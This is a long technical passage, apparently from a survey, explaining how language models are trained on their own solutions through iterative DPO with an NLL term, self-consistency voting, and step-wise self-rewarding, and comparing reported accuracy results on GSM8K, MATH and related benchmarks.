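| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| Standard DPO, one round | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
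| DPO with the NLL term, round 1 | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 20.8% | 86.7% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

The second row corresponds to the first round of STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method that also trains a model on its own correct solutions. The model first tries to solve each problem. When it fails, STaR gives it the known answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. STaR then fine-tunes the model only on the solutions from either step that reach the known answer, and repeats the process.

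That omission seems to hurt training. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned on the chosen solutions alone, the probability of the rejected solutions rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones. Right and wrong solutions to the same word problem share most of their wording, so learning to write one also makes a model more likely to write the other. Training on the contrast between them raised the probability of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

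The experiment also tests whether newer answers help when the number of pairs is held fixed. Early work on iterative DPO didn't isolate this effect, because its second round had both newer answers and more prompts. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round brought GSM8K accuracy to 74.8%, while splitting the same total over two rounds brought it to 78.0%. New solutions from the improved model therefore helped more than additional ones from the old model.

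The gains shrank quickly, from 17.5 percentage points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth, partly because every round used the same problems. On ARC-Challenge, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, as fewer questions remained that the model sometimes got wrong. Still, the final model's accuracy on GSM8K with a single answer per question was well above the 70.7% that the starting model reached by majority vote over 32 solutions.

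### How training can make the chosen solution less likely

Standard DPO did worse than plain fine-tuning on both mathematics sets, even though it trained on the same chosen solutions plus the wrong ones. Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities during training on GSM8K and found that the gap between chosen and rejected solutions kept widening while the chosen solutions became less likely. The DPO loss permits this, as in the cafeteria example.

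Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, explain why training tends to go that way. DPO changes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions, and the gradient of $\log\pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. As the rejected solution becomes rare, its $\pi$ becomes tiny, so its term dominates the gradient. Training then mostly lowers the probability of the rejected solution, which can lower that of the chosen one too if they share much of their text. The probability they lose moves to other outputs, and the loss function doesn't favor the correct ones.

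The NLL term lowers the loss when the chosen answer becomes more likely. Suppose that in the cafeteria problem the reference model gives the worked solution, which is 40 tokens long, a log-probability of −20. As before, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one give the same DPO loss as −1 and −6. The NLL term adds 18/40 = 0.45 in the first case and 21/40 = 0.53 in the second, so the first case now has the lower total loss.

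The NLL term also keeps pushing up the chosen solution's log-probability at a constant strength, while DPO's push fades to almost nothing as the margin grows. At the start of training, DPO's push has a strength of beta times the gradient weight, or 0.05, and the NLL term adds 0.01 for a 100-token solution. In Pang and colleagues' runs with the term, the chosen solutions became more likely throughout training.

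Fine-tuning the model on the chosen solutions before DPO did not make up for leaving out the NLL term. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned this way and then ran standard DPO, accuracy was 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH, lower than standard DPO had reached without the fine-tuning. With the NLL term, the first round on GSM8K gave 73.1% whether or not the model had been fine-tuned first.

### A setting in which the NLL term did harm

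Xiong and colleagues tried the same term and got the opposite result. They trained Google's Gemma 1.1 7B to solve problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing to reason. After fine-tuning the model, they ran three rounds of DPO with 30 solutions per problem, using the known answers to label the solutions.

| Gemma 1.1 7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| After full fine-tuning | 77.5% | 46.1% |
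| + three rounds of DPO | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| + DPO with the NLL term (best result, from round 2) | 81.7% | 49.5% |
| After only 100 steps of fine-tuning | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| + one round of DPO | 57.8% | 27.9% |
| + one round of DPO with the NLL term | 61.0% | 30.1% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the starting model has had too little training on this kind of problem. Full fine-tuning used 510,000 solutions that another model, Mixtral, wrote for the GSM8K and MATH training problems. A model that has already imitated so many good solutions gains little from imitating more, and may lose variety that later rounds need. Llama 2-Chat was a general assistant without this training, so it resembled the model fine-tuned for only 100 steps.

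During the third round, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it. The term kept their probability higher, as intended, but the model trained with it was less accurate. A falling probability of the chosen solutions is therefore a warning sign that can accompany either good or bad training.

The amount of fine-tuning probably isn't the whole explanation, because standard DPO still did poorly after fine-tuning in Pang and colleagues' experiment. Their fine-tuning was much lighter, but the two studies also differ in model size, the use of code and the number of pairs per problem (ten against one). The learning rate may matter too. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, Xiong and colleagues saw the model's reasoning collapse after a few steps, and they settled on 4 × 10⁻⁷ for this model. Pang and colleagues used 7 × 10⁻⁷, but on a much larger model and with smaller batches,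 so the figures are not directly comparable. Nobody has varied all of these factors together, so it seems safest to tune alpha and include zero among the values tried.

### Iterative DPO compared with online reinforcement learning

Since 2025, much of the work on training models to reason has used online reinforcement learning with the same check on the final answer. The model samples solutions to a small batch of problems, a program marks them, and the model is updated before it samples again. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution's reward with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. Iterative DPO generates new training data far less often, which might make it perform worse.

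In small experiments, iterative DPO has performed about as well as online reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) ran six rounds of DPO without an NLL term on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. The training used 8,000 problems from MATH and paired correct solutions with wrong ones. Average accuracy over five test sets rose from 32.0% to 48.2%. Two models that other groups had trained by online reinforcement learning, from the same starting model and on the same amount of data, averaged 48.8% and 47.7%. The differences between these three averages mean little, because one of the test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer there would raise the average by 0.7 points.

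The DPO run took less than a day on four A800 graphics processors. The online runs took a day and a half on 32 H100s and a day on eight A100s. The comparison is rough because the processors differ in speed, but DPO clearly used much less compute than the larger online run.

How recently the model wrote its solutions seems to matter more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares versions of DPO that differ in how often the model writing the solutions is updated to the latest parameters. It is never updated in offline DPO, updated after every training step in online DPO, and updated at longer intervals in semi-online DPO. On mathematics with known answers, the online and semi-online versions performed similarly, and both did much better than offline DPO. Online DPO was slightly better than GRPO. Iterative DPO can be seen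 as a semi-online method with very long intervals, which would explain why it does so much better than a single round.

The reference model also needs updating. When the researchers left it unchanged, the length of online DPO's answers collapsed. Xiong and colleagues reached 79.9% on GSM8K with a fixed reference model and 83.9% when they replaced it every round.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, directly compared GRPO with iterative DPO on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. With long reasoning switched on, the best average over five test sets was 34.8% for GRPO and 40.6% for iterative DPO. Rao and colleagues report that limited resources kept them from testing GRPO on larger models, so the result is weak evidence about training at scale.

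The benefit of iterative DPO depends heavily on the starting model. In another of Tu and colleagues' experiments, one round with known answers raised the four-test average of Qwen2.5-7B from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama 3.1 8B only went from 25.4% to 25.7%. Even where accuracy rises, the model may not be solving problems it couldn't solve before. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, Qwen2.5-7B's single-answer accuracy rose from 64.2% to 74.2%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 88%. Xiong and colleagues similarly found that with more than 16 attempts per problem, the models did about equally well before and after preference training.

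Training with known answers therefore seems mainly to make the model more likely to write correct solutions it could already produce. Tu and colleagues warn that DPO lacks the exploration needed to keep improving over long training runs. Their comparison covers a short run on a small model and does not show whether iterative DPO would keep pace with online reinforcement learning over a much longer run.

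### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Every result so far relies on a check that ignores the reasoning steps. In the previous section's invented example, a teacher needs two pens for each of 30 pupils, and pens come in packs of 12. Suppose a solution divides 30 by 12, rounds 2.5 up to 3, and adds 2 because each pupil gets two pens. This gives the correct answer, 5. With 40 pupils, the same steps would give 6 packs when the teacher needs 7. An exact-match check would put this solution in the correct group, and training could favor it over one that reasoned properly but made a mistake in the last line.

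Rao and colleagues measured how common such solutions are. They took problems on which a model had given both right and wrong final answers, and had human experts re-mark solutions that had passed the answer check. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both a passing and a failing solution.

| Share of passing solutions marked as faulty | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
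|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

These rates are far higher than the two in 50 that Wei and colleagues found in 2022, partly because Rao and colleagues left out problems that the model always got right. The results also matter for self-judging, because one language model reported roughly half as many faulty solutions as the experts and the other roughly a quarter as many. Judges like these would miss many faulty solutions.

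The share of unsound solutions among those that pass the answer check rises with difficulty, for the same reason that a self-judge's errors matter more when most solutions are wrong. Suppose that every sound solution passes the check and that 5% of unsound ones do too. Unsound solutions then make up about 5% of those that pass when half of all solutions are sound, and 49% when only one in 20 is. Sampling more solutions brings harder problems into the training data, which raises the share of unsound solutions that pass.

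This may explain why more sampling does not always help. In Rao and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, iterative DPO with 16 solutions per problem averaged 21.5% after one round and 20.7% after four. With two solutions per problem, it finished at 21.7% while training on a third as many pairs. They attribute this to lucky guesses, but the runs with 16 solutions also moved the model further from the reference model, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. On Qwen3-4B, sampling 16 solutions was slightly better than sampling two (57.8% against 56.7%).

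Wrong known answers cause a related problem. Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the known answers with zero. With 16 attempts, the model produced a solution ending in the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. But sampling less did not protect accuracy, which ended at 12.7% with two attempts and 19.1% with 16.

Their own method, PACE, samples two solutions. If both are wrong, it gives the model one of them and the known answer, and the model writes a corrected version, much as in STaR. A filter then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model, continuing from the remaining steps, reaches the known answer again. PACE averaged 22.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 21.7% of ordinary DPO with two solutions, and ended at 20.4% in the test with false answers. Xiong and colleagues had earlier used a simpler filter that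 discarded solutions where the model ignored a bug in its code and gave the memorised answer.

A chain of thought can also be free of errors and still have no effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two measures. First, they cut the chain off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If it barely changes, the answer was already determined before the reasoning. Second, they removed the answer from the chain and had GPT-4o mini work it out from the remaining steps, once with the original question and once without. Matching results indicate that the steps are clear enough to follow without the question.

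Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises with some mathematics. They used online reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but the reward likewise depended only on the final answer. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Several of the mathematical tasks improved on both measures, so the effect may be weaker on problems that need step-by-step reasoning.

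Both measures improved when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small number of solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, with no clear loss of accuracy. The first measure is a self-reward because it uses only the trained model's own probabilities. In the reward, it supplements the known answer with information about the steps, whereas Self-Consistency Preference Optimization replaces the known answer with a majority vote over final answers only.

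## Self-Consistency Preference Optimization: the majority answer as the reward

Pang and colleagues used known answers to decide which solutions were right, so they could train only on problems that someone had already solved. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, dropped that requirement. Their method, ScPO, takes the final answer reached by most of the model's solutions and treats it as the known answer. On GSM8K, ScPO came within half a percentage point of training with known answers. The main objection is that when most of a model's solutions share a mistake, ScPO trains the model to make that mistake more often.

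### Why agreement is evidence of correctness

ScPO builds on self-consistency, a way to get better answers from a model without training it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write 40 chains of thought for each problem and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B reached 74.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 56.5% with greedy decoding, in which the model writes one solution by always taking the most probable next token.

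One example in "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" asks for the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled solution it calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and in another it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Correct solutions reach the same number even when their steps differ, whereas mistakes often lead to different numbers.

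With enough samples, a majority vote gives the answer the model is most likely to produce, whether or not it is right. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote over 9 solutions is then right 73% of the time, and a vote over 101 solutions is right 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy, to 27% with 9 solutions and 2% with 101.

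Most mathematical problems have many possible wrong answers, so wrong solutions often split the vote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. The right answer can still win if the wrong solutions give many different answers.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of solutions agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the solution's length-adjusted probability gave an accuracy of 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its solutions.

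### From votes to weighted pairs

One round of ScPO has five steps:

1. The current model writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. A program counts how many solutions reach each final answer.
3. It picks a random solution with the most common answer as the chosen one and a random solution with the least common answer as the rejected one.
4. It drops the problem if the most common answer has too few votes. In the first round, the threshold is four of the eight.
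5. Training on the remaining pairs produces the next model, as in Pang and colleagues' method.

Each pair has a weight that depends on how clearly the chosen answer won. With $V(y)$ for the number of solutions that share the final answer of $y$, and $k$ for the number of solutions sampled, the weight and the loss are

$$w(x) = \frac{V(y_w)-V(y_l)}{k}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ScPO}} = w(x)\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

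The expression in brackets is the loss that Pang and colleagues used, which adds the NLL term to DPO. Prasad and colleagues set alpha to 1 and beta to 0.5. If the two answers have the same number of votes, the weight is zero and the pair has no effect.

Suppose the eight solutions to the problem about Henry split 5, 2 and 1 between three answers. The winner has more than four votes, so the pair stays, with a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, which halves its contribution to the gradient. The pair's effect on the model depends on where the right answer, 25, came in the vote.

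| Five votes | Two votes | One vote | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (right) | 40 | 45 | Prefer a right answer to a wrong one |
| 40 | 25 (right) | 45 | Prefer one wrong answer to another |
| 40 | 45 | 25 (right) | Prefer a wrong answer to the right one |

The weight is 0.5 in all three rows because it depends only on the vote counts. In the second row, the right answer isn't in the pair, but it probably still becomes less likely because the NLL term raises the probability of the solution that ends in 40. If the winning answer gets seven votes in the next round and another answer gets one, the weight rises to 0.75, whether or not the winner is right.

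### Almost as good as known answers

Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B Base, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, for two rounds. They compared ScPO with three other ways of using the model's own solutions. The first was Pang and colleagues' method, which uses known answers. The second used an external reward model, ArmoRM, to score the solutions and paired the best with the worst. The third, from *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), fine-tuned the model only on solutions that reached the majority answer.

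| Accuracy after two rounds | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote over eight | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote over eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reward model | 50.11% | 61.25% | 18.08% | 22.64% |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | 56.71% | 62.55% | 16.96% | 20.20% |
| ScPO | 63.91% | 71.11% | 19.72% | 24.58% |
| Known answers | 64.29% | 72.56% | 20.32% | 26.88% |
| Known answers, plus votes on new problems | 66.64% | 74.75% | 20.48% | 26.92% |

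With one answer per problem, the starting model's accuracy was 41.17% on GSM8K and 14.46% on MATH. ScPO raised these scores by 22.74 and 5.26 points. In one passage of the paper, the 22.74-point gain is attributed to a single round, but the table shows 61.03% after the first round, a gain of 19.86 points, and 63.91% only after the second. Some of this improvement may come from formatting, as in Song and colleagues' experiments, because the starting model had only been pretrained and had to answer without examples.

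ScPO's lead over fine-tuning comes mostly from contrasting chosen solutions with rejected ones. When Prasad and colleagues gave every pair the same weight, accuracy after two rounds was 62.62% on GSM8K, still about 6 points above fine-tuning. Weighting the pairs added 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH. However, voted accuracy on MATH was a point higher without the weights, which contradicts the paper's claim that they help on every measure.

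The fairest comparison between ScPO and training with known answers is the first round on GSM8K, where both used only GSM8K's own training problems. ScPO reached 61.03%, and training with known answers reached 61.41%. In the second round, and in both rounds on MATH, ScPO also trained on model-written problems that the run with known answers didn't have, so part of ScPO's performance there comes from those problems. A repeat with Llama-3.1 8B Base gave similar results, with ScPO slightly behind on GSM8K (64.22% against 65.50%) and slightly ahead on MATH (23.20% against 22.86%).

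In the last row of the table, the labels come from known answers for the original problems, at full weight, and from votes for the new ones. This combination gave the best results, though on MATH its advantage over known answers alone was tiny.

### How closely votes track correctness

Prasad and colleagues tested whether votes track correctness by comparing the most and least common answers on the test problems with the known answers. Using Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, they found a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. On GSM8K, the correlation rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem, from 0.39 with two to 0.65 with four and 0.89 with sixteen. With very few solutions, often no answer gets more than one vote.

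Voting also ranked wrong solutions above right ones less often than the external reward model, ArmoRM, did on all the problem sets, even though ArmoRM's training data included material from GSM8K and MATH. Voting produced more ties, but these do no harm because they have no weight.

These correlations are averages. ScPO also improves its labels by leaving out problems on which the model's answers disagree. The table shows one round on MATH with different thresholds for this filter. The third column gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions minus that of the rejected ones, which Prasad and colleagues could compute because MATH has known answers.

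| Share of votes needed | Pairs | Chosen minus rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.44% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.34% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.36% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.76% |

A stricter threshold gives better pairs but fewer of them. At 50%, only about 600 of the 6,700 training problems from MATH yielded a pair, and problems written by a model supplied the other 1,200 pairs. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it can already solve fairly reliably, and the hardest ones are left out.

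### Where outside information still enters

Prasad and colleagues call ScPO unsupervised, and its loss uses no known answers. But they set aside about 800 problems with known answers from each training set, and used accuracy on those to choose the threshold and to decide which of the copies saved during training to keep. Someone without labelled problems would have had to guess the threshold, which matters a great deal. On MATH, the first round gained 2.9 points with a threshold of 50% and only 0.3 with 70%.

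Llama-3 8B Instruct wrote each new problem after being given four existing ones as examples. Prasad and colleagues had avoided using this model as the starting point for the mathematics experiments because it might have been trained on the known answers to GSM8K and MATH. Here it wrote only the questions, so it couldn't pass on answers directly, but a purely pretrained model might have written worse questions.

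ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, what each person drinks and so on. Two rounds of ScPO raised the share of puzzles that Llama-3 8B Instruct solved completely from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.2% of Llama-3 70B Instruct, a model almost nine times as large. Fine-tuning on majority solutions reached 16.8%. Most of the improvement was on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles, it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

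But ZebraLogic has no separate training set, so the model trained on the test puzzles themselves, without their solutions, and on reworded versions of them. The larger models did not train on these puzzles in this experiment, which makes the comparison with them unfair. Results on GSM8K give a rough idea of how much training on test problems helps. A third round of ScPO reached 64.21% using the training problems and 65.35% using the test problems, again without answers.

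### What happens as the answers converge

The share of votes for the winning answer rose with every round on all three sets of problems. This makes pairs harder to find, because when all eight solutions to a problem give the same answer, there is no answer to reject. For such problems, Prasad and colleagues sampled eight more solutions at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, in the hope that one would give a different answer.

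On GSM8K, the number of training problems that yielded preference pairs fell from 5,300 in the first round to 1,400 in the second, partly because Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold from 50% to 70% of the votes. They raised it because the model had become more consistent. On MATH, the number rose from about 600 to 1,200 because more problems had a clear majority. The third round on GSM8K's training problems added only 0.3 points.

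Majority-vote accuracy stopped improving even earlier. Between the first and second rounds it fell from 71.49% to 71.11% on GSM8K and from 25.70% to 24.58% on MATH, while single-answer accuracy kept rising. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a more consistent model gains less from voting.

The labels may be another reason for the stall. ScPO always marks the majority answer as the better one, so training on a pair can make the model reach that answer more often, but can't teach it to prefer a different one. Where the majority is wrong, the model can improve only through what it learns from other problems. It does seem to learn this way, since the first round raised voted accuracy on GSM8K to 71.49% from either 51.80% or 58.80% (the paper gives both figures for the starting model). The stall also doesn't happen with every model. With Llama-3.1, voted accuracy kept rising in the second round,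 from 71.95% to 75.13% on GSM8K and from 27.74% to 30.10% on MATH.

### When the majority is wrong

The threshold and the weights protect against scattered mistakes, but they make shared mistakes worse. A wrong answer with seven of the eight votes passes the threshold and gets a higher weight than a correct answer with five.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why more samples don't solve this. Take a problem with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the answer that the model gives most often is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote over a limited number of samples misses the model's most common answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is then

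$$B + (1-2B)\,V$$

As the number of samples grows, $V$ shrinks exponentially, leaving only $B$. This is why the vote over 101 solutions in the earlier example was right 98% of the time in one case and 2% in the other.

Without outside information, a decisive majority for a wrong answer generally can't be distinguished from one for a right answer. The researchers therefore address only sampling noise. They train with online DPO on majority votes and make more conservative updates on problems where the vote was close. With Qwen2.5-3B, this adjustment raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on 83 competition problems and from 72.3% to 73.3% on 500 problems from MATH.

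Wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all repeat it. On science questions, these errors were about as frequent in large Qwen and Llama models as in small ones, while other errors became rarer as the models got larger. Tan and colleagues did not test mathematics, where long solutions may leave more room for disagreement.

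ScPO's extra sampling could do harm when all eight solutions reach the same wrong answer. A solution sampled at the higher temperature that reaches a different answer may be correct, yet it becomes the rejected half of the pair. Checking answers against a second model would catch many of these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong about a question, Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

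Even when the majority answer is wrong, it may do little damage if the model learns from many problems at once. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates that majority votes and known answers produce from the same solutions, using GRPO instead of DPO. In large batches, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from other problems. On all five models tested, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction on average, because the errors from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out.

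On this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the correctness labels at random, and the average direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct, the average update's cosine similarity to the proper direction fell from about 1 to 0.29.

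They also found that a wrong majority answer can become right after training on other problems. Of 66 hard MATH problems on which Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a right one after a short training run on other problems, about three times as many as chance variation in the sampling would produce. Training with known answers still worked better over the whole run, raising majority-vote accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with only 77.2% for training with votes.

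It is unclear how much of this reassurance applies to ScPO. Wilson and colleagues expect wrong votes to do more harm when training repeats the same problems until the errors accumulate. ScPO trains on the same pairs up to ten times per round, in batches of 16. In long online training, where votes serve directly as rewards, the errors can reinforce one another until accuracy collapses. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which this happened.

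Getting outside labels for only selected pairs costs less than labelling everything. *CoAct* (2026) builds pairs from consistency, as ScPO does, then has an outside annotator check some of them and swaps the chosen and rejected answers where the vote put them in the wrong order.

### Answers that a program can compare

Voting works only if a program can tell whether two solutions reached the same answer. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, and *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes majority voting as strictly limited to such tasks. ZebraLogic is a difficult case because two solutions agree only if every cell of their tables matches. Prasad and colleagues had to sample 16 solutions per puzzle and accept answers with as few as two votes in the first round.

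Two correct proofs or two good summaries almost never match word for word, so each would get a single vote and every preference pair would have a weight of zero. Prasad and colleagues suggest a looser measure of consistency for open-ended tasks but do not test one.

Even when the final answers are easy to compare, the vote doesn't account for how the model reached them. ScPO picks the chosen solution at random from those with the majority answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning is as likely to be picked as a sound one.

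## Process-based Self-Rewarding: judging one reasoning step at a time

A majority vote compares only final answers, and Self-Rewarding Language Models gives each whole solution a single score, so neither shows where in a chain of thought a mistake happened. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model compare several versions of its next reasoning step and trained it to prefer the best one. Over three rounds, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose by more than 4 points, much more than when whole solutions were scored. But most of that gain comes from a handful of problems, and the model had learned from outside sources how to judge steps.

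### Why one score says little about a long solution

Suppose a ten-step solution fails because of an error in step 7. A single low score applies equally to that step and to the six correct steps before it. Credit assignment is the task of working out which part of an output earned its reward, and DPO on whole solutions does this only by averaging over many preference pairs. The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so lowering the probability of a rejected solution tends to lower the probability of its correct steps too. Over many pairs, similar steps in chosen solutions offset this effect.

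Labels on whole solutions become less informative as problems get harder. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that most of a model's solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong adds little. They compared a reward model trained on one label per solution with a process reward model (PRM), which predicts whether each step is correct. For the PRM, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4, and OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. They trained the PRM on labels only up to the first mistake, so for a wrong solution the step labels add only the location of that mistake.

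Each reward model then picked the solution it rated best out of 100 for each of 234 questions from recent American school exams in mathematics and science. The PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where only the labels differed. Lightman and colleagues did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether step rewards would improve it.

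Scoring has a further weakness. To give a solution 3 out of 5, a judge has to apply the same standard every time, whereas a comparison only requires it to notice a difference between two short texts. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge:

| GPT-4o's task | Consistency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Score a whole solution | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Compare two candidate steps | 0.84 | 0.88 |

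This test changes two things at once, replacing solutions with steps and scores with comparisons. The agreement figures may also be hard to compare, because a random choice between two steps would match a person's about half the time, while a random score out of 5 would match much less often.

### Six candidates for the next step

In each round, the current model builds solutions one step at a time:

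1. Given the problem and the steps so far, it writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares the candidates in pairs, explaining each time which is better in correctness and helpfulness.
3. A program counts how many of the other five each candidate beat.
4. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step of a preference pair, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step.
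5. The winning step joins the solution, and the process repeats from there.

If all six candidates have the same number of wins, the program discards the previous step and its preference pair, and the model tries that step again. This tie can happen only if some verdicts are inconsistent, because six candidates make 15 pairs, and 15 wins can't be divided equally among six.

In the example problem, a teacher needs two pens for each of 30 pupils and buys them in packs of 12. The solution so far has one step, "30 × 2 = 60 pens." The win counts here are invented.

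| Candidate for step 2 | Wins |
|---|---|
| "60 ÷ 12 = 5, so the teacher needs 5 packs." | 5 |
| "Divide the 60 pens by the 12 in each pack." | 4 |
| "60 ÷ 12 = 6, so the teacher needs 6 packs." | 3 |
| "After one pack, the teacher still needs 48 pens." | 2 |
| "Add 5 spare pens, which makes 65." | 1 |
| "30 ÷ 12 = 2.5, so the teacher needs 3 packs." | 0 |

The first candidate becomes the chosen step and the last becomes the rejected one. In the middle of the table, the judge wrongly ranks a step with an arithmetic error above a slow but correct one, but this does no harm because neither candidate enters the pair. A mistake at the top would be worse, since it would mislabel the pair and add to the solution a faulty step that every later candidate would have to build on.

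The search takes a lot of computation. If the model judges each pair once, an eight-step solution requires 48 candidates and 120 written judgments, while Yuan and colleagues used 12 judgments for each prompt. But the search yields up to eight preference pairs instead of one. Zhang and colleagues used only 400, 800 and 1,200 problems in the three rounds.

### DPO on a single step

Write $s_{<l}$ for the steps already in the solution, $s^b$ for the best candidate for step $l$ and $s^w$ for the worst. The loss is

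$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^b\mid x,s_{<l})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^b\mid x,s_{<l})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^w\mid x,s_{<l})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^w\mid x,s_{<l})}\right)\right]$$

This is ordinary DPO with the earlier steps treated as part of the prompt. Including them in both answers would make no difference, because their log-ratios would be identical and cancel. The update therefore acts only on the text of the two competing steps, and the earlier step "30 × 2 = 60" is neither rewarded nor penalized.

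Step-wise DPO is older than this method. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes a method called Step-DPO, which trains only on the first wrong step of a solution, paired with a correct step from the same point. Step-DPO uses stronger language models to tell good steps from bad ones, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Zhang and colleagues instead have the model label its own steps and form pairs throughout the solution, even where all six candidates are correct.

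A theorem in *GPO* (2025) gives the condition under which such training favors steps that lead to right answers. It uses a step's advantage, which is the expected final reward after taking the step minus the expected final reward before it. If the reference model solves a problem 60% of the time from the current point and 80% of the time after a certain step, that step has an advantage of 0.2. When the reference model supplies both candidates and the one with the higher advantage always wins, step-wise DPO has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage divided by beta. That policy is

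$$\pi^{*}(s\mid x,s_{<l})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,s_{<l})\,\exp\!\big(A(s)/\beta\big)$$

where $A(s)$ is the advantage. The formula has the same form as the one behind DPO, with a step's advantage in place of a whole answer's reward. But Zhang and colleagues' judge doesn't estimate advantages. It looks for correctness and helpfulness, and a step can be correct without making a right answer any more likely. How far the theorem applies depends on how closely those verdicts track the chance of success.

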